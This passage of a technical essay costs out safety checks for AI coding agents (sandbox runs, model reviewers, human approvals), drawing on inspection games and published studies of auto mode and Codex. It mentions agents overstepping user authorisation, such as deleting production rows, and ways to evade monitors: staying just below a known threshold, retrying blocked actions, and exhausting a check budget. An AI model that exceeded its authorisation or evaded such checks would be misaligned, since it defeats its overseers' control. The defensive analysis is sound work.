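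| Action | Rule to apply before any score |
| --- | --- |
| Reading or searching ordinary project files | Allow |
| Editing ordinary project code | Allow, and run the affected tests later |
| Editing a startup file, hook or security setting | Send to a judge |
| Running a project script, build target, package installer or compiled tool | Always run in the sandbox |
| Deleting or overwriting files chosen by a wildcard or variable | Always run in the sandbox |
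| Sending a message, making a payment or deploying to a live service | Hold for a judge or a person |
| Other shell commands | Run in the sandbox if the score is above the threshold |

The rules should require a sandbox run for any unfamiliar command, because a list of dangerous commands will always be incomplete. Even `git commit`, which seems only to record changes, can start a hook script stored on the machine. Anthropic's classifier treats commands joined by `&&` as a single action, and a rule based on action type needs to do the same. Otherwise, a harmless first command could exempt the script that follows it from testing.

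These rules would send many long builds and package installations to the sandbox, but a system that keeps the state after an allowed run doesn't have to repeat them.

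## Setting the threshold under a fixed budget

An operator can calculate the threshold by comparing the time and compute a check uses with the harm it prevents. The threshold is very low if the operator can run unlimited checks, and much higher if compute or time is limited.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an action has a probability p of being harmful and would cause a loss L if it were. A check costs c, detects a share d of harmful actions and blocks a share f of harmless ones. Each false block costs B. Without the check, the expected loss is pL. With the check, the expected cost is

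c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB

The check is worthwhile when this is less than pL, which rearranges to

p > (c + fB) / (dL + fB)

For example, suppose a check costs $0.02, a false block costs $1 and a harmful action costs $1,000. Let d be 84.3%, the share of harmful commands that CAPER blocked on the tasks with hidden damage, and let f be 1%. The break-even probability is then 0.03/843.01, or about 1 in 28,000. The $0.02 is a high estimate, since the earlier estimate for checking a short command was $0.0014.

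The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. Anthropic reports that a false block in auto mode usually makes the agent retry once, which is consistent with a cost of $1 per false block. But when nobody is present to take over, auto mode ends the process after repeated denials, and losing an overnight job costs far more. A developer's waiting time can also cost more than the check.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
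| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 28,000 |
| The harmful action would cost $10 | 1 in 280 |
| A false block costs $50 | 1 in 1,600 |
| A developer paid $100 an hour waits 3.7 s | 1 in 6,300 |
| The same developer waits five minutes for a test suite | 1 in 100 |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, price alone does not justify skipping any checks. But 10,000 checks at 3.7 s each take more than ten hours, so limited capacity and delay are stronger reasons than price to ration them.

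The detection rate d should count only harm that nothing else would have stopped. The danger of `git push --force` is clear from the command itself, so d is close to zero and a sandbox run isn't worthwhile, even if the action is very likely to be harmful.

### When blocking is better than checking

The break-even formula compares checking an action with letting it run, but the operator could also block the action without checking it. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this choice for agents that rely on remembered facts, such as a shipping address stored sixty days ago. An agent can send routine documents there without confirming the address, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They prove that as the harm from a mistake grows, the best decision can change from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without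 a check. Declining becomes best when the check is so unreliable that even a good result leaves too much risk.

The same calculation works for sandbox runs. Let K be the cost of blocking a harmless action outright. K is probably higher than B, because a sandbox run gives the agent a specific reason that helps it find another way. A check is better than an outright block when

c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB < (1 − p)K

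Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being harmful, K is $20, and the other values are the same as in the first example. The operator should allow the action if the possible loss is below about $3.50, run it in the sandbox if the loss is between $3.50 and about $12,600, and block it if the loss is higher. If the sandbox detected 99% of harmful actions instead of 84.3%, the upper limit would rise to about $198,000.

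A check is worth running only if at least one possible result would change the decision. Wang and colleagues show why it's a mistake to value a check by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of a fixed action. Averaged over the possible results, the risk is the same after a check as before. In the 1% example, the sandbox would flag 1.8% of such actions, and 46% of those would be harmful. Of the other 98.2%, 0.16% would be harmful, so the average is still 1%. The benefit comes entirely from blocking the actions the sandbox flags.

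Wang and colleagues tested a system that selects checks by this principle in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. Its checks used 33.9% fewer resources than those of a fixed policy with the same information. Neither policy allowed a harmful action, but the selective system allowed an action in only 44% of cases, so caution accounts for part of that result. In a second environment, its checks used 21.3% fewer resources, but the share of tasks completed fell from 30.5% to 28.0%. These results are stronger evidence that the system saves resources than that it makes agents safer.

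Valuing checks one at a time can also make a system stop checking too early, because two checks may change a decision only when used together. In one configuration, a system that valued checks individually executed only 17% of the safe actions. When it looked two checks ahead, it executed 100% of them, but the average resources used for checking rose from 0.06 to 1.2 units.

### Ranking by harm prevented per second

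With a limited number of seconds for checking, an operator can't check every action above the break-even probability. If a check takes t seconds, its net benefit per second is

(pdL − (1 − p)fB − c) / t

The operator should rank actions by this ratio and work down the list until the time runs out. Replacing a check with one that has a higher ratio would prevent more harm in the same time. A few seconds can go unused at the end because a check can't be split, but this matters little when each check is short compared with the budget.

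Ranking actions by harm prevented per second can give a very different order from ranking them by suspicion score. Suppose we have 3,000 s to check two groups of actions, and every harmful action would cause the same loss.

| Group | Actions | Chance of harm | Time per check | Expected harmful actions reached per 1,000 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 4% | 60 s | 0.67 |
| B | 300 | 1% | 5 s | 2 |

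An operator who starts with the highest scores spends all 3,000 s on 50 actions from group A, which include 2 harmful actions on average. Testing group B first takes 1,500 s and covers 3 harmful actions on average. The remaining 1,500 s is enough to test 25 actions from group A, which include 1 more harmful action on average. Ranking by harm per second thus covers 4 harmful actions instead of 2. With a detection rate of 84.3%, the sandbox would catch 3.4 of them instead of 1.7. Group A should go first only if a harmful action in group A would cause more than three times the loss of one in group B.

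The last check that fits in the budget also shows what another second would be worth. In this example, more time would go to group A, where each second prevents about $0.56 of expected loss. Economists call this the shadow price of the budget. Writing it as λ (lambda) gives a threshold that takes the budget into account:

p > (c + λt + fB) / (dL + fB)

The budget adds λt to the cost of each check, so longer checks have higher thresholds. With λ at $0.56, the threshold is 4% for a 60-second check and about 0.34% for a 5-second one.

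The shadow price can also show that the budget is too small. A price of $0.56 per second is about $2,000 an hour, far more than the $0.10 an hour that the earlier examples assumed a sandbox costs. An operator in this position should rent more sandboxes, unless the limit is how long users will wait.

Some experimental evidence suggests that distributing checks unevenly saves effort. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a method that ranks possible steps in a maths problem before sending any to a compute-intensive verifier, and uses more verifier calls where the best step is uncertain. The method was more accurate than three standard approaches while making 44% fewer verifier calls. However, a system solving a maths problem can go back after a bad step, which an agent working on a live system can't always do.

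### Equal checks and the Neyman-Pearson lemma

If every check takes the same time and has the same detection rate, and every harmful action would cause the same loss, ranking by harm per second is the same as ranking by probability of harm. This is closely related to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Applied here, the lemma implies that flagging the actions with the highest likelihood ratios detects the largest share of harmful actions for a given false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the available evidence if an action is harmful, divided by its probability if the action is harmless.

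The likelihood ratio is linked to the probability of harm by Bayes' rule:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

If every action has the same prior odds of being harmful, ranking actions by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by probability of harm. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) proves a similar result for a fixed number of checks that use equal resources, where the best policy is to check the records with the highest probabilities given the evidence. An operator who already follows this order can catch more harm with the same number of checks only by improving the score or the checks.

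The lemma also covers ties. If 50 actions share the score at the threshold and there is time to test only 20, choosing the 20 at random catches as many harmful actions on average as any other method. Auto mode's filter produces many ties because it outputs only yes or no.

### A full day of checking

Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions in a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter with the error rates of auto mode's first stage flags 8.5% of the 9,990 harmless actions and 93.4% of the harmful ones, about 858 in total, and the sandbox runs only those.

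| Result | Filter, then sandbox | Sandbox for every action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox runs | 858 | 10,000 |
| Checking time at 3.7 s per run | 53 minutes | 10.3 hours |
| Harmful actions caught | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5 | 100 |

The filter removes more than 90% of the sandbox work and misses an average of about 0.5 harmful actions. About 1 in 92 actions that reach the sandbox is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall and about 1 in 14,000 among those the filter clears.

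That is still above the break-even probability of 1 in 28,000, so running the remaining 9,142 actions would be worthwhile if time had no value. On average, it would prevent $556 in losses, while the checks would cost $183 and the extra false blocks would cost $91. The net gain would be $282, but the checks would take another 9.4 hours. If an hour of delay costs more than about $30, the filter is the better choice.

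These figures make the filter look better than it is because multiplying 93.4% by 84.3% treats its errors and the sandbox's as independent. That would require the sandbox to be equally good at catching the harmful actions that the filter flags and those it misses. But a filter that reads text tends to miss actions that look ordinary, and some of those do damage that only a sandbox run would reveal. Many of the actions it flags are already clearly dangerous from the text, and the open question is whether the user gave permission.

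Suppose five of the ten harmful actions are visible in the text and five are hidden in scripts. The filter still catches 93.4% of the visible ones but only 14.7% of the hidden ones, the rate at which gpt-oss-safeguard blocked hidden damage in Wu and colleagues' tests. The filter and sandbox together then catch 4.6 harmful actions instead of 7.9, while running every action in the sandbox still catches about 8.4.

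This problem is likely because the 52 unauthorised actions in Anthropic's test set came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set can't include harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this set, so the filter may miss more than 6.6% of new cases. Even without these problems, the result from 52 actions is consistent with a miss rate from about 2% to 17%.

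Requiring a run for every project script and build target, whatever its score, avoids part of this loss. The operator should first subtract the time for those runs from the budget, then apply the threshold to what remains.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A suspicion score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of harm, so that about 1% of actions scored at 1% are harmful. When all checks are alike, an uncalibrated score can still put actions in the right order. But the break-even rule and any comparison between checks of different lengths require an actual probability. In the example with two groups, if the true rate of harm in group B were 0.3% instead of 1%, group A should be tested first.

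Classifiers often greatly overestimate the probability of harm because developers train them on sets in which harmful actions are common. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and the classifier gives an action a 90% chance of harm. It has raised the odds of harm from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of 9. If only one real action in 1,000 is harmful, the starting odds are 1:999 and the corrected odds are 9:999, so the probability of harm is about 0.9%. This correction works only if harmful actions in practice look much like the harmful actions in training, and harmless actions look much like the harmless ones.

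Wang and colleagues measured calibration by sorting predictions into bands and averaging the gap between the predicted and actual frequencies. The average gap was 0.319 with a model's own stated confidence and 0.082 after they fitted the predictions to labelled examples. The fitted predictions were accurate enough for their benchmark, where two-thirds of the proposed actions would have done harm if the agent had taken them. But an average gap of 0.082 would be useless where one action in 1,000 is harmful, because it is 82 times the rate being estimated.

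A small average gap can also be misleading when harm is rare. At this rate, a score that gave every action a zero chance of harm would have an average gap of only 0.001 but would be useless for selecting actions. Operators should therefore check the bands around the threshold separately.

Checking the lowest bands takes a lot of data. A sample of 1,000 actions with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful actions. To be 95% confident that a band's rate is below 1 in 28,000, an operator would need about 84,000 actions from that band with no harm among them. A tight budget usually puts the threshold much higher, where harmful actions are more common and the estimates need less data. It is better to estimate rates for a few broad groups of actions than to rely on small differences between very low scores.

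### Spreading the budget over a day

If the operator checks actions in order of arrival until the budget runs out, a busy morning can leave too little budget for the afternoon. Suppose the budget is 3,200 s for an eight-hour day, slightly more than the 858 checks take. On a normal day, the filter flags about 107 actions an hour. If it flags twice as many in each of the first two hours, checking them uses half of the budget. Even if the rate then returns to normal, the budget runs out about two hours early, and about 208 flagged actions go unchecked.

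The operator can avoid this by raising the threshold after the busy period. The remaining time is enough for about 73 checks an hour instead of 107. The same number of flagged actions go unchecked, but they are now the ones with the lowest priority rather than the ones that arrived last. To rank the flagged actions this way, the filter must output a score, not just a yes or no.

Ideally, the shadow price stays the same throughout the day. If a second of checking would prevent $0.50 of harm in the morning and $1 in the afternoon, moving time from the morning to the afternoon would prevent more harm. The operator can't know the afternoon's actions in advance, but can estimate the price from previous days and adjust it as the day goes on.

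Unspent money or model calls can be used later, but unused sandbox time is lost. When a sandbox is idle, it therefore makes sense to check any action above the break-even probability, provided the delay to the agent is acceptable. As a queue forms, the threshold should rise, because each additional check also delays those behind it.

### What to do when the budget is spent

Fokou's PARALLAX has a fixed budget of 100 language-model checks a day by default. After the hundredth check, it relies on its rules and classifiers. In the full-day example, checking unclear cases in order of arrival would use up the 100 checks in less than an hour and reach about one of the ten harmful actions. Fokou built PARALLAX as a personal agent, which probably produces far fewer unclear cases, but the default would be much too low for a busy team.

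The published tests don't establish Fokou's claim that the system remains safe without the language model, because the language model settled 73 of the 280 attacks in the test set. Fokou also acknowledges that a flood of doubtful requests could use up the limit before a harmful one arrives. The daily cap, which Fokou presents as a protection against this, only limits the bill, and actions that come after the flood still get a weaker check. Separate limits for each agent or session would stop one from using up the checks the others need.

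Raising a suspicion takes much less effort than investigating it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) measured this in 300 runs of an agent that searches software for security flaws. Testing a possible flaw took 11.1 times as long as suggesting one, and testing used 73.8% of the agent's time. The paper proposes defending software by adding harmless code that looks vulnerable, so that an attacker's agent wastes time testing it. A repository full of harmless but suspicious-looking scripts could use up a checking budget in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

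The operator should decide in advance what happens to each type of action when the budget runs out. The choice depends mainly on whether the action can be undone and whether it can be delayed.

| Action | Response when the budget is spent |
| --- | --- |
| Changes only files covered by a snapshot | Allow, keep the snapshot and check later |
| Can be undone with some work, such as a database change with a backup | Use a fast classifier or fixed rules, with a stricter threshold |
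| Can't be undone but can wait, such as publishing a release | Hold until there is time for a check |
| Can't be undone and can't wait | Block |

Under the break-even formula, reversible actions can go ahead because their possible loss is smaller. If restoring a snapshot reduces that loss from $1,000 to $5 of repeated work, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in 140. This applies only if someone discovers the harm while the snapshot still exists and the sandbox has held back any outgoing data. Otherwise, the possible loss is still $1,000.

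Holding an action for a check also needs a time limit, or the agent could wait indefinitely. PARALLAX denies requests to a person if nobody answers within five minutes. It also blocks an action when one of its checks crashes or loses its connection. The operator can foresee the budget running out, unlike a crash, so the system can start reserving checks for irreversible actions while some remain.

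In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that manage networks and computer systems, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) recommend setting such rules according to an agent's authority. They propose a written contract for each level of authority that specifies the permitted tools, the required evidence, the limits on execution and the duty to roll changes back. They found much better evidence for agents that only read and diagnose than for agents that change live systems, so an operator has more reason to reserve checks for agents that can make such changes.

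### Known thresholds and random selection

The Neyman-Pearson lemma assumes that the evidence doesn't change in response to the test. A fixed threshold works less well against someone who knows it and can adjust an action to score just below it. The author of a malicious package could do this deliberately. An agent could also learn to do it without planning to, if its training rewards finished tasks and blocked actions prevent it from finishing them.

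Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, initially for arms control. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to detect violations by an inspectee who may benefit from them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents these games as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspectee can manipulate the data.

In the simplest version, a violation gains the inspectee g and costs a penalty P if the inspector inspects. Each inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violation is worth r. No fixed choice is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee stops violating and the inspections become a waste. If the inspector then stops, violations pay again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the standard solution, in which both sides act at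 random:

- The inspector inspects with probability g/P, which makes a violation worth nothing on average.
- The inspectee violates with probability k/r, which makes an inspection worth exactly its cost.

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, so a larger penalty reduces how often the inspector needs to inspect but doesn't change how often violations occur. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) covers inspections that sometimes miss a violation, and the solution is still random. In the simple version, a detection rate of d raises the required inspection rate to g/(dP).

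Suppose an attacker loses 20 times as much by being caught as it gains from a successful violation. With a detection rate of 84.3%, the operator would need to check about 5.9% of the actions below the threshold at random to deter it. In the full-day example, this adds about 540 runs to the 858 and takes another 33 minutes. The extra runs would catch only about one harmful action a month, so they are useful mainly for deterring attackers and estimating how many harmful actions the filter misses.

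Deterrence depends on a real penalty. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter violations if breaking the rules has a lower expected payoff than following them. If a blocked agent can try again, the penalty is close to zero, and attempts may still be worthwhile even if every action is checked. The operator might penalize an attacker by finding and removing the malicious package, or an agent by ending the session or withdrawing a permission. Random checks do little to deter an agent that is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve, as in Anthropic's 52 test actions.

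A limited budget adds the question of when to use the inspections. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses a game with m inspections spread over n periods, in which the inspectee can count the inspections already used. With m smaller than n, the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i)·bᵐ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to m. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods from n, and b is the penalty divided by the gain from an undetected violation.

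With one inspection, ten periods and a penalty equal to the gain (b = 1), the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/11. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/10 in the second period, then to 1/9, and so on. Overall, each of the first nine periods is equally likely to be inspected, and the last is twice as likely. An inspectee who plans one violation can still expect 82% of the gain. With five inspections, this falls to 20%.

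The formula uses only the number of periods left, the number of inspections left and the size of the penalty. It doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so an operator can use it without knowing what earlier checks missed. In the model, once the inspector has no inspections left, an inspectee who knows this can violate in every remaining period without risk. An operator should therefore keep some random checks for the end of the day and prevent agents from seeing how much of the budget remains.

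An operator doesn't need to keep its checking policy secret. Von Stengel shows that if an inspector commits to a random schedule in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership, the inspectee does best by obeying the rules for as long as inspections remain. An operator can likewise publish the probability of a check, as long as nobody can predict which of the agent's actions the system will choose. The system should make each random choice outside the agent's environment and only after the agent has submitted its action.

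Checks below the threshold are more efficient if their probability rises with an action's score and possible loss. A single rate would use many checks on file listings and other actions with almost no potential for harm. With varying rates, an action just below the threshold might have a one-in-three chance of being checked, and a harmless-looking package installation a one-in-fifteen chance. Slightly lowering an action's score then no longer guarantees that it avoids the sandbox.

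## When to ask a second model or a person instead

More sandbox testing doesn't help much with a force push, because the open question is whether the user wanted the branch's history rewritten. A trusted model can look for the answer in the user's messages, and a person can answer directly.

### What each check can see

The table's figures for the trusted model are the time and cost of CAPER's approver. Its figures for the person assume ten seconds of attention from a developer paid $100 an hour.

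| | Sandbox run | Trusted model | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Effects inside the sandbox | The text it receives | The prompt and their own intentions |
| Time | 0.5 s plus the command's running time | About 3 s | Seconds if present, hours if not |
| Cost | $0.00015 for a 5-second command | $0.0013 | $0.28 |
| Main failure | Can't tell wanted effects from unwanted ones | Misreads what the user agreed to, or lacks a fact it needs | Approves without reading |

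A model's judgement depends heavily on what the operator gives it to read. Anthropic settled on giving auto mode's classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When the classifier was also given the agent's messages and tool outputs, it did worse on the real unauthorised actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of those actions but blocked others that users had plainly asked for. One drawback of the chosen inputs is that, when the agent tries to delete a particular job, they don't show whether it got the job's number from a query or made it up.

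Paying for a stronger model may not make up for missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studied models that judge other models' written answers. A judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one didn't close the gap left by a missing source. Written answers differ from shell commands, but OpenAI reports a similar result from training a model to review code. The model found more faults and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code.

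A person knows what they meant, which neither a sandbox nor a model can observe. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people use this knowledge when granting permissions. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. But only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

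Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful with its permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers, who may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

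### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 study compared the decisions of 1,053 paid testers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands. A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked in a coding environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Each tester saw one dangerous command, but it was only text in a prompt, so approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

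| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Auto mode's rate stayed flat during a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition probably explains much of this decline, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

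Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had fewer intentions of their own to compare the command with. The study therefore measures attention more than a person's ability to say what they authorised. The commands were also more clearly dangerous than the real unauthorised actions, of which auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either side of the study.

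Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users choose the mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. In Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an engineer at the technology company Gusto describes doing this for production infrastructure. Such choices could produce part of the gap even if manual approval were as safe as auto mode.

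These catch rates affect when a prompt is worth a person's time. Suppose a harmful action would cost $1,000, false blocks cost nothing, and the person catches 13.6% of harmful actions. A ten-second look is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 490. At the 5% catch rate of a long session, the chance must be above 1 in 180. Each unnecessary prompt takes up time and may also make later prompts less valuable.

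Anthropic still advises users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who really does check every action.

### Fewer and larger questions

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This may be because people think harder about one large question than about a hundred small ones. If so, an operator should ask the user to approve the plan and leave most of the steps to automated checks.

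Users may reject plans more often than individual commands for reasons other than closer attention. Most individual commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A plan combines many decisions, and if users objected to 3% of decisions, independently of each other, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of plans containing 16 decisions. Rejecting a plan is also easier than interrupting work that has begun, and users may be objecting to the design rather than to a safety risk. A 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

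Two experiments that Salerno and colleagues summarise give mixed support for asking people larger questions. In one, 48 participants preferred confirming work at points during a task to confirming it only at the end. In the other, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most rules to "ask", so they were still prompted about individual actions, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

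A finished code change may be a better unit for review than either a command or a plan. *まだPRで疲弊してるの？* (2026), a summary by the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews finished changes. After automated tests and reviews, a classifier assigns each change to a risk level. Low-risk changes need no human approver, medium-risk ones need one, and high-risk ones need two. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team later had to reverse fell by over 40%. These figures come from the company and reflect all of its checks together, so they don't show how much the risk levels contributed.

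Grouping questions like this works for code because a change can wait for review and the team can reverse it afterwards. The agent needs to ask about each payment or outgoing message separately, before it happens.

The content of the question may matter as much as its size. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. These developers may just be more careful, but a list of changes also gives a reviewer something specific to check.

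### How Codex routes its requests

OpenAI's Codex uses the edge of its sandbox to decide which actions need approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent has to make a request when it wants to:

- run a command with wider permissions
- use network access that the sandbox blocks
- edit files outside the permitted directories
- call an outside tool that requires approval
- open a new website in the browser

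By default, these requests go to the user, as OpenAI's settings guide explains. With automatic review turned on, they go to a separate Codex agent that only approves or denies them. Unlike auto mode's classifier, this reviewer sees relevant tool outputs. It can also make read-only checks to find missing information, but it doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve even a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation.

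Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI separated the two roles. Training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat an approval as one more obstacle. They illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
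| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The user answers three questions instead of 720, which at ten seconds each takes half a minute instead of two hours. The figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. The reviewer never sees the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox.

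Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare Codex and Claude Code. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using outside content to try to redirect the agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when automatic review was on. None succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode. But even without auto mode, the success rate against those models averaged only 0.09%, so the test provides almost no evidence about which reviewer is better. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

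### Turning to a person after repeated blocks

A single block rarely needs a person's attention. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time when an action is denied. But repeated blocks suggest either that the classifier keeps making the same mistake or that the agent keeps trying to do something the user hasn't authorised, and a person can resolve either problem.

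Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. An approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so the second limit stops an agent whose denied requests are spread among approved ones.

If errors were independent, auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% would almost never trigger these limits. Three particular harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times, and twenty false blocks would take 5,000 actions on average. In practice, an agent often retries much the same action, and a classifier that wrongly blocked it once will probably do so again. The limit on consecutive blocks therefore brings in a person fairly quickly when the classifier is mistaken.

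The limits also restrict how many times an agent can attempt a harmful action. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and the agent tries three versions of the same one. If the errors were independent, at least one would get past the classifier 43% of the time. With ten attempts, this would rise to 84%.

The person who takes over has seen few prompts in that session, so they are more like Anthropic's testers early on than testers who had seen 50 prompts. But even the early testers caught only about 17%. Showing the person the blocked actions and the reasons for blocking them would probably help more than just resuming ordinary prompts. Codex partly does this by listing recent denials, and the user can approve one exact action from the list for a single retry. The reviewer takes that approval into account but can still refuse. Auto mode has a category of actions that its classifier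 should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside site. To do one of these, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### When two checks share a blind spot

Adding a second check often helps less than its miss rate suggests. If one check misses a share m₁ of harmful actions and another misses m₂, the share that both miss is

m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. Two judges that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, they would miss the same 10%, and the second judge would add nothing.

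In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused 13.6%, or about 16. Using both checks would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. An operator choosing a second check should therefore measure how many of the first check's misses it catches.

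Language models share many errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Upgrading both judges may therefore lower each one's miss rate while increasing the share of misses they have in common.

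Evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more shared errors among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The second study had models judge which of several answers was better. That task is closer to approving an action than answering multiple-choice questions is, but neither study tested agent actions.

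Changing the model may not be enough, and *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) helps explain why. When three copies of a model had to interpret a teammate's behaviour, all three were wrong together 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Most of this excess came from cases that were hard for every model, so mixing models removes the errors peculiar to one model but not the errors on those cases.

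Agent actions are often hard to judge because the harm isn't in the text. Suppose that of 100 harmful actions, 60 are visible in the command and 40 are hidden in scripts. A text-based judge that catches 90% of the visible ones and none of the hidden ones misses 46 in total. Adding a second such judge reduces the total only to about 41, even if their errors on the visible actions are independent, because both miss all 40 hidden ones. If their errors were independent across all 100 actions, they would both miss only about 21. Replacing the second judge with a sandbox check that catches 84.3% of the hidden actions and no additional visible ones reduces the total to about 12.

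A person can miss the same problems as a text-based judge. If a prompt shows only `make clean && make`, it gives the user no more evidence about what the Makefile does than the judge has.

### Combining the checks

A second check should add evidence that the first one lacks. In CAPER, the system by Wu and colleagues, the sandbox provides such evidence to the approving model. That model can only allow or block an action, so an operator who wants it to refer actions to a person has to add a third option.

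The model could check separately whether the effects go beyond what the task needs and whether the user agreed to them. If the effects fit the task, the action goes ahead. If they are harmful and nothing in the request could cover them, the system blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent. If the effects are clear but the request is ambiguous about whether it allows them, the system prompts the user to decide. The prompt should state the effect, such as "Delete three database tables?" rather than "Allow `make migrate`?"

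The share of actions that reach a person has to be small. Vorwerck describes an early prototype at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, in which a small model approved routine actions, roughly 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person through Slack. At that rate, a session of 500 actions would produce 50 prompts, and after 50 prompts Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands. Nuro's engineer dropped the prototype when auto mode became available.

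The table applies this approach to six common actions.

| Action | Route | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the project's tests | Sandbox only | The effects are local and the result is pass or fail, so there is no question of consent |
| Run an unfamiliar script | Sandbox, then a model reads the report | The command doesn't show the effects, and the model can compare them with the task |
| Migrate a database | Run on a copy and compare the tables, then a model; a person as well if the database is live | A copy reveals lost data, but only the owner can accept the loss |
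| Force-push | Look up the branch and destination, then a model; a person if the request doesn't clearly cover it | The effect is known, so the question is permission |
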